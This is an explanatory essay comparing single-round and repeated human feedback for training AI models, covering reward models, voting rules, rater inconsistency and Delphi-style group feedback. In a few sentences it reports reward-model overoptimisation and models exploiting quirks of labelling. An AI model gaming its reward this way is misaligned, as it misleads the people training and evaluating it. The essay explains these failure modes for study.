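# Repeated and single-round feedback for combining human preferences in AI training

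## What changes between one round of feedback and the next

Developers of AI assistants ask many people which of a model's responses they prefer. They combine the answers into one result, which they use to train the model or to judge which of two models is better. Researchers call this process of asking elicitation, whether people reply with ratings, comparisons, rankings or written opinions. A round is one pass of elicitation in which nobody's answers affect what anyone else sees or is asked. A developer can stop after one round, or change something and ask people again.

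Suppose somebody asks an assistant for the quickest way to clear ice off a car windscreen, and the assistant gives two replies. Reply A is two lines long and recommends a kettle of boiling water. Reply B is longer, recommends a scraper and de-icer, and correctly warns that boiling water can crack cold glass. Five people read both replies. Ana, Chloe and Dev prefer B, while Ben and Ewa prefer A. If the developer stops there, the design is single-round elicitation, and B wins by three votes to two.

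The developer could instead show all five people a comment from Ben and then ask them again. Ben has poured boiling water on his car every winter for ten years and never cracked the windscreen. If Ana and Chloe then change their minds, A wins four to one. This is iterated elicitation, in which a later round of human answers depends on an earlier one. If Dev had written the comment, about the windscreen he had to replace, the second vote might have gone five to nil for B. The result can depend heavily on what people see between rounds, and the second vote alone doesn't record what they saw.

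### From preference labels to a trained model

Each of the five answers becomes a preference label, a record that a person preferred one response to another. The standard way to train an assistant using these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer first trains a language model to follow requests, then trains a reward model on the preference labels to predict which response people would prefer, and finally adjusts the language model until its responses score well on the reward model.

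A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, r. To fit it, the developer needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden strength and sets the chance that a person picks response y1 over response y2 equal to y1's share of their combined strength. With each strength written as the exponential of a score, this becomes

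P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y2) − r(y1)))

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible under the formula.

The best fit to the first vote on the windscreen replies alone would put B about 0.41 above A, while the best fit to the second alone would put A about 1.39 above B. The formula can't include Ben's comment, so a reward model fitted to the second vote favours the boiling water. The formula also doesn't distinguish three people who firmly prefer B and two who firmly prefer A from five waverers who would each pick B 60% of the time. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman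 and colleagues (2024) object in particular to fitting one reward model to people who differ. Doing so is already an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many answers into one group result, and they consider it opaque.

In the last step the language model, which researchers now call the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left alone, this tends to go wrong. The labels cover only responses from the starting model, and as the policy moves away from that model it produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The policy can then score ever higher while what people prefer stalls or gets worse, a failure known as overoptimisation. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting. In the version that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*,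 use, the policy maximises

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers it with y, π_start is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is 0.69 β for a reply that training has made twice as probable, and 2.3 β for one that it has made ten times as probable.

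*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score r with β times the log ratio above, so training widens the gap in this value between the preferred and rejected responses.

### What a later round can change

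Suppose the developer asks the five drivers about A and B again three days later, with no comment from Ben and nothing else changed. Some answers will still differ, because chance affects every answer in each round. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a small sample of ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. When the first preference had been slight, they kept it in only 17 of 29 comparisons.

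Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They looked only at inconsistent cases, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. They also argue that some of the variation is not noise, because people without a settled view form one on the spot from whatever they notice, and they may notice something else next time.

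A second round can also change what people know. Ben's comment is group feedback, which is information about other participants' answers or reasons that a person sees before answering again. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), one annotator and four language models labelled public comments on proposed rule changes, looked at one another's labels, and revised their own. The annotator first read one comment as being about the health of less affluent people, then widened that to the health of the whole population after seeing a passage that one of the models had quoted. Five different framings of the comment still remained.

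Discussion seems to increase agreement. When researchers compared summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

Sometimes the question put to labellers changes between rounds. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on the InstructGPT models, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user in the training data but told labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Someone who finds response A more helpful and response B more truthful would choose A under the first instruction and B under the second, without changing their mind. A developer can also choose the next question based on earlier answers, for instance by dropping pairs on which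 everyone already agrees.

The text can also change between rounds. Ben and Ewa complain that reply B is too long, so a writer cuts it to two lines, keeping the scraper, the de-icer and the warning, and shows the group the new version as reply C.

The model that writes the text, called the policy, can also change. Once a developer has trained it on the first labels, it will answer this prompt and every other one differently, including prompts that nobody in the group has seen, whereas rewriting B changes only one reply. People can then judge the new responses, and some developers have had them do so every week. In each iteration of the loop described in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), the developer draws prompts, samples two responses to each from the current policies, and obtains a preference between them.

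These changes often happen together. When a developer brings the same people back a month later to judge a new model's replies, the model and the text have changed, and each person's judgments contain new random noise. If the result is better, the developer cannot tell from that alone which of these changes caused it.

### Agreement, endorsement and accuracy

People who run repeated rounds often say they want consensus, which can mean at least three things. Agreement is how close people's answers are to one another, whether or not they are right. One simple measure is the share of pairs of people who give the same answer. Endorsement is how far people accept the group's result, even if it isn't their first choice. Accuracy applies only to questions of fact, such as what boiling water does to cold glass.

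To see these come apart, let the developer also ask each driver whether the winning reply would be acceptable as the assistant's answer. The rewritten reply C needs a few more details. Say that it goes to the group straight after the first vote, without Ben's comment. Ben and Ewa still like A best and put C second, Ana and Dev like B best and put C second, and Chloe now puts C first and B second. On first choices A and B tie. A Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, scores C at 6, B at 5 and A at 4, so C becomes the group's result. (Common training objectives amount to an implicit Borda count, as An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note.)

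| | First choices | Pairs of people who agree | People who accept the result | Is the result right about the glass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | B 3, A 2 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 5 | Yes (B) |
| After Ben's comment | A 4, B 1 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 5 | No (A) |
| After the rewrite | A 2, B 2, C 1 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 5 | Yes (C) |

The numbers are invented, but ordinary conditions could produce the same pattern. Ben's comment led people to agree on a mistake. The rewrite divided their first choices but produced a reply that all five could accept. A developer who tracked only agreement would keep the comment and discard the rewrite.

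The same problem arises in real training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned against judging a finished model with the labellers whose preferences trained it. A good score then shows only that the model fits their judgements, not that those judgements capture what matters, and training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process. The 95% agreement among researchers who had discussed a comparison has the same limit, since it doesn't show whether discussion made them right more often. Conitzer and colleagues, who want developers to borrow from voting theory, also distinguish between two benefits they expect: more accurate feedback on questions of fact, and broader buy-in.

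Many comparisons don't involve a question of fact. If A and B differed only in warmth of tone, the developer could not aim for accuracy and would have to decide whether to seek matching answers from people or a result they accept.

### Asking people again or asking a reward model again

In every case so far, a person answers again, but much of the training that developers call iterative collects no new human answers. Iterative training means training in stages, each on newly generated responses, while offline training uses a fixed set of labels. Either a person or a model can label the new responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a typical cycle for DPO, in which the current policy writes several responses to each prompt and a fitted preference model, rather than a person, picks the best and the worst. The survey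 *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) covers variants in which one model both writes and judges the responses, to address the high cost of new human preferences. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now consist of one AI model's ratings of other models' outputs.

A reward model fitted to the drivers' first vote will score B 0.41 above A however many times the developer runs it. Ben's comment was not in its training data, so it does not affect the scores. The model can also score reply C, which is useful, but that score is extrapolated from the five drivers' votes on A and B.

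A reward model trained on old human judgements can still help improve a policy by labelling new responses. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), policies trained on a reward model's labels usually beat policies that learned directly from the offline data, and the best model came from the third iteration. The same paper considers this approach second best to collecting fresh human feedback, because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. The "ground truth" used to rank the policies was also a larger reward model rather than a group of people.

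Wolf and colleagues study RLHF that gathers new preferences after each stage, using a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This is a reasonable way to study overoptimisation at a bearable cost. However, it provides little evidence about what real people do when asked twice, because the reward model gives the same answer to the same pair every time.

### The same number of judgements

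The drivers gave ten judgements over two rounds, so comparing the second vote with the first means comparing ten judgements with five. Extra judgements are useful even when nothing changes between rounds. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common label from three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, without any labeller having to reconsider.

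A fair test therefore gives both designs the same number of human judgements. For example, it compares five people who vote twice on A and B with ten people who vote once, or with five people who each vote once on two different pairs. If the people who voted twice still give the better result, the change between rounds explains the difference. Labels from a reward model don't count as human judgements, so if people label 1,000 pairs and a reward model then labels another 100,000, the total is still 1,000.

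Ben spent time writing his comment, and the other four spent time reading it. A repeated design whose judgements only match those from a single round has therefore probably taken more time.

A fair comparison also assumes a well-designed single round. A writer who foresaw that people would find B too long could have offered C alongside A and B from the start. Given their rankings above, the five drivers would then have chosen C in the first round.

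## What one round of ratings records, and what asking again adds

A developer who has collected one round of answers still has to choose an aggregation rule, and that choice can decide the winner. Suppose five people rank three replies from best to worst. Three rank them X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X.

Three of the five people put X first, giving it a majority, and it beats each of the other replies by three votes to two when people compare them in pairs. Under a Borda count (two points for a first place, one for a second), Y wins with 7 points, ahead of X with 6 and Z with 2. Y scores higher than X because nobody put Y last, while two people put X last.

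The Borda result also depends on which other options are on the list. If the developer had left out Z, the same five people would have given X three points and Y two. Adding Z changes the winner, even though hardly anyone likes it.

Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the five people rate the replies from 1 to 7 instead. If the three who prefer X give X 7 and Y 2, and the other two give X 2 and Y 4, then X has the higher average, 5.0 to 2.8. If the three give X 7 and Y 6, and the other two give X 1 and Y 7, then Y has the higher average, 6.4 to 4.6, even though each person still ranks the two replies in the same order as before.

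### The voting rule inside a reward model

A developer who trains a reward model may never consciously choose a rule. Suppose each of the five people compares every pair of replies, which gives 15 preference labels. X wins six comparisons, three against Y and three against Z. Y wins seven, two against X and all five against Z. Z wins two, both against X. These totals are the Borda scores again, because a person's ranking gives each reply one Borda point for every reply below it.

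The Bradley-Terry model then turns those wins into scores. The fitting procedure raises a reply's score if the reply won more comparisons than the model predicts and lowers it if the reply won fewer. It stops once predicted and actual wins match for every reply. If every pair is compared equally often, a reply with a higher score has more predicted wins than a reply with a lower one, because it has a better chance against any third reply and a better than even chance when the two meet. The scores therefore rank the replies in the same order as their total wins, which is the Borda order.

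For these 15 labels, the best fit puts Y 0.31 above X and 1.55 above Z. It predicts that people will choose X over Y 42% of the time, although three out of five chose X, because one score per reply cannot reproduce all three votes. The order also depends on how often the developer asks about each pair. If people compared X with Y more than twice as often as the other pairs, X would score highest.

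Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count if the developer draws pairs at random and has unlimited comparisons. The proof covers any "hidden context", their term for whatever affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the label or what instructions they had. A real reward model learns from limited data and has to score replies that nobody compared, so it will follow the Borda order only roughly.

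In one of their examples, the first of three replies has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. The second has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and the third has a value of 2 for everybody. The first reply beats both of the others by majority vote and has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 and 2. But the second has the highest Borda count, because 90% of people prefer it to the third.

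In another example, a college-admissions assistant learns from the preferences of its users, most of whom come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the few who need the money.

Collecting more of the same labels would not fix this. Suppose half of the users gain 3 from a reply and half lose 1, so the average user gains 1. Now suppose half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the average user loses 1. In both cases, half of the users prefer the reply to no reply, and asking them again would not change that. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They also found that comparisons generally do rank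 replies by average benefit if people's differences amount to independent noise of the same kind for every reply.

Sometimes a developer can learn more from the labels already collected, without asking anyone for a second answer. In the same paper, researchers trained reward models on a public dataset in which people had judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick assistants into giving one. The researchers then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each reply rather than a single score, and used the low end of each range to compare replies. That cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Their result also implies that labellers can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences,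 as voters can in any Borda count.

### What the answer format leaves out

People who rate two responses one at a time can give both the same score, but they cannot say that both are good if they are only asked to choose between them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested how far these two formats lead to the same preferences. The researchers collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, choices between pairs of responses, with "equal" as an option. They converted the ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated response as the winner. The two formats gave different results in 59% of 500 comparisons by people and in 58% of about 42,000 comparisons by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo.

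Most of the 59% comes from ties, which makes it less alarming. The two formats gave opposite preferences in only 14.2% of the human comparisons. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a preference. Ties are common on a seven-point scale when most responses are decent, and about 80% of these scored above 4. Someone who sees two responses side by side may still prefer one, even if both deserve a 6.

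Some of the mismatch is probably ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one annotator's pairwise choices with the majority choice of three others, counting a tie against a preference as half a match, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring, the ratings and rankings agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the format seems to have made about as much difference as changing the annotator.

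The format people used to evaluate responses affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. People then compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model. When they chose between pairs, the small model's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and to 45.1% with the one trained on rankings. When they rated each response separately, the gains were 5.0 percentage points with the ratings model and 4.3 with the rankings model. Ranking data therefore looked about twice as useful as ratings data when people chose between pairs, but almost no different when they gave ratings. These models are several generations old, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to newer ones.

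In June 2026 Chua, Lee and colleagues, in *Hidden Consensus*, reported on 20 people in Malaysia who judged AI-written replies to 107 prompts about local life, on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three replies, and three people marked each reply as acceptable or not. They didn't have to pick a winner and could accept all three replies or none.

The researchers counted a reply as supported if at least two of its three judges accepted it. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79.4%), two or more replies were supported, so keeping only the most accepted reply would discard at least one that a majority had accepted. For one prompt, about using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a reply with practical office advice, and two of them also accepted a reply about the tension between national identity and business custom.

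Much of the 79.4% comes from people accepting 65% of the replies they judged (625 of 963). If each judgement had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more supported replies, so the figure isn't evidence of a hidden consensus on particular replies. When all three judges had to accept a reply, 23 prompts (21.5%) had two or more such replies, against about 18% expected by chance. That is a small difference for a sample of 107 prompts.

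Even so, people in the study accepted more than one reply in 70% of cases. A format that forces a single choice cannot record that several replies were acceptable. An assistant trained on such choices may still produce some of the others, because a reward model scores every reply and a policy can go on producing a runner-up that scores nearly as well as the winner.

A developer can fix this without a second round by asking people both which replies they would accept and which they like best. In the opening example, the answers might show that all five people accept Y and only three accept X.

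### Asking the same question twice

In the simplest second round, the developer asks the same people the same questions again and averages all the answers. Strictly speaking, this isn't iterated elicitation, because the developer could have planned both rounds from the start. But it shows how much the extra answers in any other second round would help by themselves.

Suppose n people each rate a reply k times, and the developer wants to know the average rating in the population they come from. Each answer differs from that average for two reasons. The person may be generally harsher or kinder than most, and the variance of these lasting differences between people is B. Each person's answers also fluctuate from one occasion to the next, with variance W. However often somebody answers, they bring only one lasting difference, so averaging divides B by the number of people. The fluctuations are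 new each time, so averaging divides W by the number of answers. If all of these deviations are independent, the variance of the overall mean is

B/n + W/(nk)

With B and W both equal to 1 and a budget of 20 judgements, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | From differences between people | From fluctuations within people | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, once each | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
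| 10 people, twice each | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 5 people, four times each | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 person, 20 times | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

The fluctuation term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of judgements. Asking fewer people more often makes the other term bigger. So for a fixed number of judgements, asking new people is always better than asking the same people again, unless people don't differ at all, in which case the two are equally good. To match 20 people answering once, the developer would need 15 people answering twice, which is 30 judgements. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the second answer adds even less.

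This changes if recruiting people is expensive. When B and W are equal, asking each person twice reaches a given precision more cheaply once recruiting a person costs more than two judgements, which could easily be true of doctors or lawyers. It also changes if the developer only cares about the people on the panel, for instance when tuning an assistant to one user. The panel's lasting differences are then part of what the developer wants to measure, and repeated answers are the only way to reduce the remaining noise.

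The average of many people's guesses tends to beat a typical single guess. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) tested whether a second guess from the same person also helps on factual questions. According to *Measuring the crowd within again*, they asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than one guess alone. The gain was larger for a second group, who made their second guesses three weeks later. This fits the formula, since a second guess helps more when it depends less on the first.

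Asking other people helps more than asking the same person again. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) briefly showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many they had seen. Averaging one person's answers improved accuracy, and averaging different people's answers improved it further. In a new experiment, participants first did 12 practice trials with feedback. They became much more accurate, and averaging their own repeated answers no longer helped because those answers hardly varied (W in the formula was already close to zero). Averaging across people still helped. There is therefore little to gain from asking an expert again and averaging the answers if that expert gives the same answer every time, even if other experts would disagree.

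People can also give a second estimate within a single round. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023) asked people for their own estimate and then for their estimate of what the public thinks. The average of the two was more accurate than the first estimate alone, and the method took little time.

Averaging ratings cannot remove a mistake that the raters share. If most drivers wrongly believe that it is safe to pour boiling water on a cold windshield, asking them all again will only measure that belief more precisely.

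### What repeated answers reveal

Repeated ratings can be used to estimate W, which a single round cannot provide. The estimate is half the average squared difference between a person's two ratings, provided that nothing else changed between them. When people choose between options instead, a three-to-two vote can come from voters with firm but differing views or from voters who waver, and a reward model cannot tell the two cases apart. Asking again can separate them, because people with firm views will give the same answer, whereas someone who picks the winner 60% of the time will repeat their answer only 52% of the time.

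The most detailed evidence comes from a study of moral choices rather than chatbot ratings. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order each time. Three of these were easy, and the other three were meant to divide people. The researchers analysed answers from the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

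On the easy pairs, people went against their usual choice 1% of the time or less. On the contested pairs they did so 12% to 14% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 people were consistent on all six. These percentages understate how often two answers from the same person differ. If someone makes their usual choice on a pair 86% of the time, two of their answers to it will differ about 24% of the time.

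One contested pair shows why this is useful. The first patient stood to gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second stood to gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and expected working hours. The first patient got 52.9% of all the choices, but on average people made their own usual choice 86.4% of the time. If everyone had tossed a coin each time, that average would have been about 60%. Most of the near-tie came from fairly steady disagreement between people, so asking them again would not have settled it.

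The instability doesn't seem to come from carelessness. On the contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much each person cared about each detail and used those estimates to score the patients for that person. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer. This is a problem for developers, because close calls also give the most information about where a person's preference switches.

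*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with more people, found a similar amount of instability. The 404 people analysed had each completed at least three sessions of kidney decisions. On average they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, with more changes on harder pairs. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because if somebody makes their usual choice only 80% of the time, a model that sees just the two patients cannot predict more than 80% of their answers.

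For many of the least stable people, the models also became less accurate as those people answered more questions after training. Their views may have changed, in which case a developer should prefer the later answers. But people can also change their answers because they are tired. The more stable participants tended to rely on fewer details in later sessions, which Keswani and colleagues say could reflect either fatigue or a view becoming settled. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

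Asking people for their reasons can be enough to change their answers. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a detail mattered while explaining their decisions, though nobody had shown them another person's opinion. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, then began to use it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A developer who wants considered answers could ask for a reason in the first round, before people choose, rather than waiting for a second round.

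Participants also drop out of repeated sessions. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks in the follow-up study, only 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who return may be more patient or more interested than those who drop out, and their answers may be steadier. A second-round average can therefore differ from the first simply because the group answering has changed.

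For most purposes, a developer can estimate instability within one session by repeating a small share of the questions in a different order. People might recognise a repeated question and copy their earlier answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. A same-day repeat also misses slower changes. In the follow-up study, models fitted to two of a person's sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Repeating a few questions days later would detect some of these changes, and Boerstler and colleagues recommend it for difficult questions with serious consequences. They think a single session may be enough where people's preferences are clear.

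## Showing people each other's answers and reasons

Group feedback lets people learn from one another, whereas people who answer the same question twice without new information can only reconsider what they already know. Researchers have tested group feedback for more than fifty years, mostly on questions with a known answer, where they can check whether people who come to agree also become more accurate.

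### The Delphi method

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed in the 1950s to get forecasts from experts. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four features that define it: people answer anonymously, they answer more than once, an organiser controls what they learn about each other's answers, and the group's result is an average.

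Suppose the five drivers use it to estimate how many times the glass would crack if people poured boiling water on icy windscreens 1,000 times. Each driver first answers privately. Ben says 1, Ewa 5, Ana 10, Chloe 20 and Dev 200. The organiser then sends everyone a summary, usually the median (10) and the quartiles (5 and 20), which mark off the middle half of the answers. Ben and Dev fall outside that range, so the organiser asks for their reasons and passes them on without names. Ben has poured boiling water on icy windscreens about 300 times without a crack. Dev did it once and had to replace the windscreen.

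Everyone then answers again. Ana may decide to ignore the 200, now that she knows it is based on one morning. The organiser repeats the cycle until the answers stop changing much, then takes the mean or median of the last set, counting everyone equally. The median is safer with a panel like this one, because Dev's answer alone raises the mean of the first answers to 47.

The classical version starts with an extra round that most experiments skip. In this round, panel members say which issues matter, and the organiser turns their replies into a questionnaire.

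The rounds usually stop once people's answers are stable, even if they still disagree. If Ben stays at 1 and Dev at 200, and both have their reasons, Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to continue in order to force a consensus. They suggest about three rounds with 5 to 20 people, though the evidence for this is thin. In one study they cite, accuracy rose until the fourth round, while in another it rose until the third and then fell.

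Real-time Delphi, which Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease described in 2006, has no separate rounds. People log in to a website at any time during a set period. Once someone has answered a question, the site shows them the current median, the quartiles and other people's reasons, and flags their answer if it is far from the rest. People can revise their answers as often as they want, and each change updates the summary for everyone else. This is much faster than waiting for an organiser to compile each summary. Heiko von der Gracht and colleagues found that the results were comparable to those of ordinary Delphi studies.

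The real-time version makes the results harder to interpret. People who log in early see a summary of far fewer answers than people who log in late, so two people who each revised once may have reacted to quite different information. A developer who uses this version should hide the summary from each person until they have answered, and save that first answer. The saved answers form an ordinary single round, which the developer can compare with the final result.

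### First answers and final answers

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments that compared the accuracy of Delphi groups with that of first-round answers or the average of separate people's answers. The Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two.

The evidence is weaker than that score suggests. In their 2001 chapter, Rowe and Wright report that only five of the 12 studies found a significant gain, and two of those five may have used the same data. In five more, the gain was inconsistent or not statistically significant. The remaining two found a gain only under some conditions. One of these used panels of computing staff and naval personnel, who became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on other questions. This makes sense, since people who know nothing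 about a subject can only learn each other's guesses.

Even a reliable gain between the first and last round wouldn't show that feedback caused it. The last answer is also a second or third attempt, and people's second guesses can improve an average without any feedback. The right comparison is with people who answer again but get no feedback. Rowe and Wright cite two studies that included such a group, and in both the feedback was useless or harmful. Most feedback in Delphi experiments has been just a mean or a median, with no reasons.

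Rowe and Wright tested this difference in a 1996 experiment. Some people answered again with no feedback, some saw the group's averages, and some saw other people's reasons without the averages. Accuracy improved most among people who saw reasons. They were also the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. People in the other two groups made bigger changes, which didn't tend to make their forecasts more accurate. How much people change their answers is therefore a poor measure of what they have learned, and a developer who shows labellers only a vote count is using the kind of feedback with the least evidence behind it.

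### Agreement without accuracy

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the main experimental evidence against group feedback. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, each in a separate cubicle, and answered every question five times. On two questions they saw the group's average between answers, on two they saw everyone's individual estimates, and on two they saw neither. The researchers paid for every answer that came close to the truth, so nobody earned more by agreeing with the others.

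When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the error of the group's combined estimate hardly changed, so the closer agreement was not a sign of greater reliability. The students also became more confident. With feedback, the true value was nearer the edge of the group's range. If one counts the estimates above and below the true value, the smaller count can be at most six in a group of 12, and it was about one lower with feedback than without.

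A piece of arithmetic that Lorenz and colleagues use shows how agreement can rise while the average gets no better. For any set of answers,

(mean − truth)² = average of (answer − truth)² − average of (answer − mean)²

The left side is the group's squared error, and the right side is the average squared error of the individuals minus the spread of their answers. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people answer 60, 80, 120 and 180. Their mean is 110. The average individual error is 2,200 and the spread is 2,100, which leaves a group error of 100. They then see the mean and each move halfway towards it, to 85, 95, 115 and 145. The average individual error drops to 625 and the spread to 525. The group error is still 100, because the mean is still 110.

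All four people are now closer to the truth. The same seems to have happened in Zurich. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, notes that another researcher reanalysed the data and found that individual errors had in fact fallen. This helps someone who has to act on their own estimate, but not a developer who was going to average the answers anyway, since averaging the first round would have given the same result.

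Two problems limit what the experiment shows. First, the average that students saw was a bad summary because a few enormous guesses had inflated it. For example, the true number of murders was 198, while the mean of the first estimates was 838 and the median was 170. Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's accuracy by the geometric mean, which large guesses affect much less and which was too low on all six questions. Seeing an inflated average pushed students' answers up, and Lorenz and colleagues report that this slightly reduced the group's error. A better summary might have produced a different result. Second, the experiment had only 24 sets of group answers for each kind of feedback, which Becker estimates was too few to detect the improvement he would have expected.

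### Whose answers people see

Becker expected an improvement because of a model in which people repeatedly average their own answer with the answers they see, and the result depends on who sees whom. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested this in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* with 1,360 people recruited online, who estimated quantities such as the number of calories in a plate of food.

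As Becker describes the experiment, each person answered three times. Before answering again, those in networks of 40 saw the average answer of the people they were linked to. In some networks everyone had the same number of links, while in others one central person had far more than the rest. A control group saw no one else's answers. Group estimates became more accurate in the equal networks, but in the centralised networks they were as likely to get worse as to get better.

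The equal networks improved because people with better estimates tended to change them less. In the example above, suppose the people who said 80 and 120 don't move, while the other two move halfway to the mean. The answers are then 85, 80, 120 and 145, and their mean falls from 110 to 107.5, closer to the truth. If instead only the person who said 180 doesn't move and the other three move halfway, the mean rises to 118.75.

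Showing all five drivers one comment from Ben creates an extremely centralised network, so whether the second vote is better than the first depends almost entirely on whether Ben is right. A developer can reduce this dependence on one person by showing each participant reasons from several others and showing everyone's reasons equally often.

The developer has less control in a conversation. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) treats discussion as a centralised network, because a talkative or persuasive person can sway everyone else. The group's average improves when that person's first answer is on the same side of the average as the truth. If persuasive people are no more likely than others to be right, the chance of this is the share of first answers on that side. For example, if five people answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150, the mean is 50.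 Four of them would pull the mean in the right direction if the truth is 35, but only one would if it is 70.

This could explain why some experiments favour discussion and others favour exchanging numbers. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát tested this explanation on earlier data and in a new experiment. Whether discussion helped or hurt on a question depended on the first answers, while exchanging numbers had a steadier effect. A developer can't calculate the share for a question whose answer is unknown, but could first test similar questions with known answers.

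### Averaging the results of small discussions

The best evidence for discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), which tested a live audience of 5,180 people. Each person first worked alone, answering eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

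The researchers analysed the 280 groups with complete data, which had 1,400 members. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. The number of answers can't explain this, because the 20 people in four groups gave only 24 answers in all: 20 first answers and four agreed ones. Adding people doesn't remove a mistake that most of them share, but the discussions seem to have reduced such mistakes, since the agreed answers were less biased than the average of the same people's first answers.

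Answering a second time wasn't the reason either. On the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first ones reduced the error by less than 3%, however many people the researchers included.

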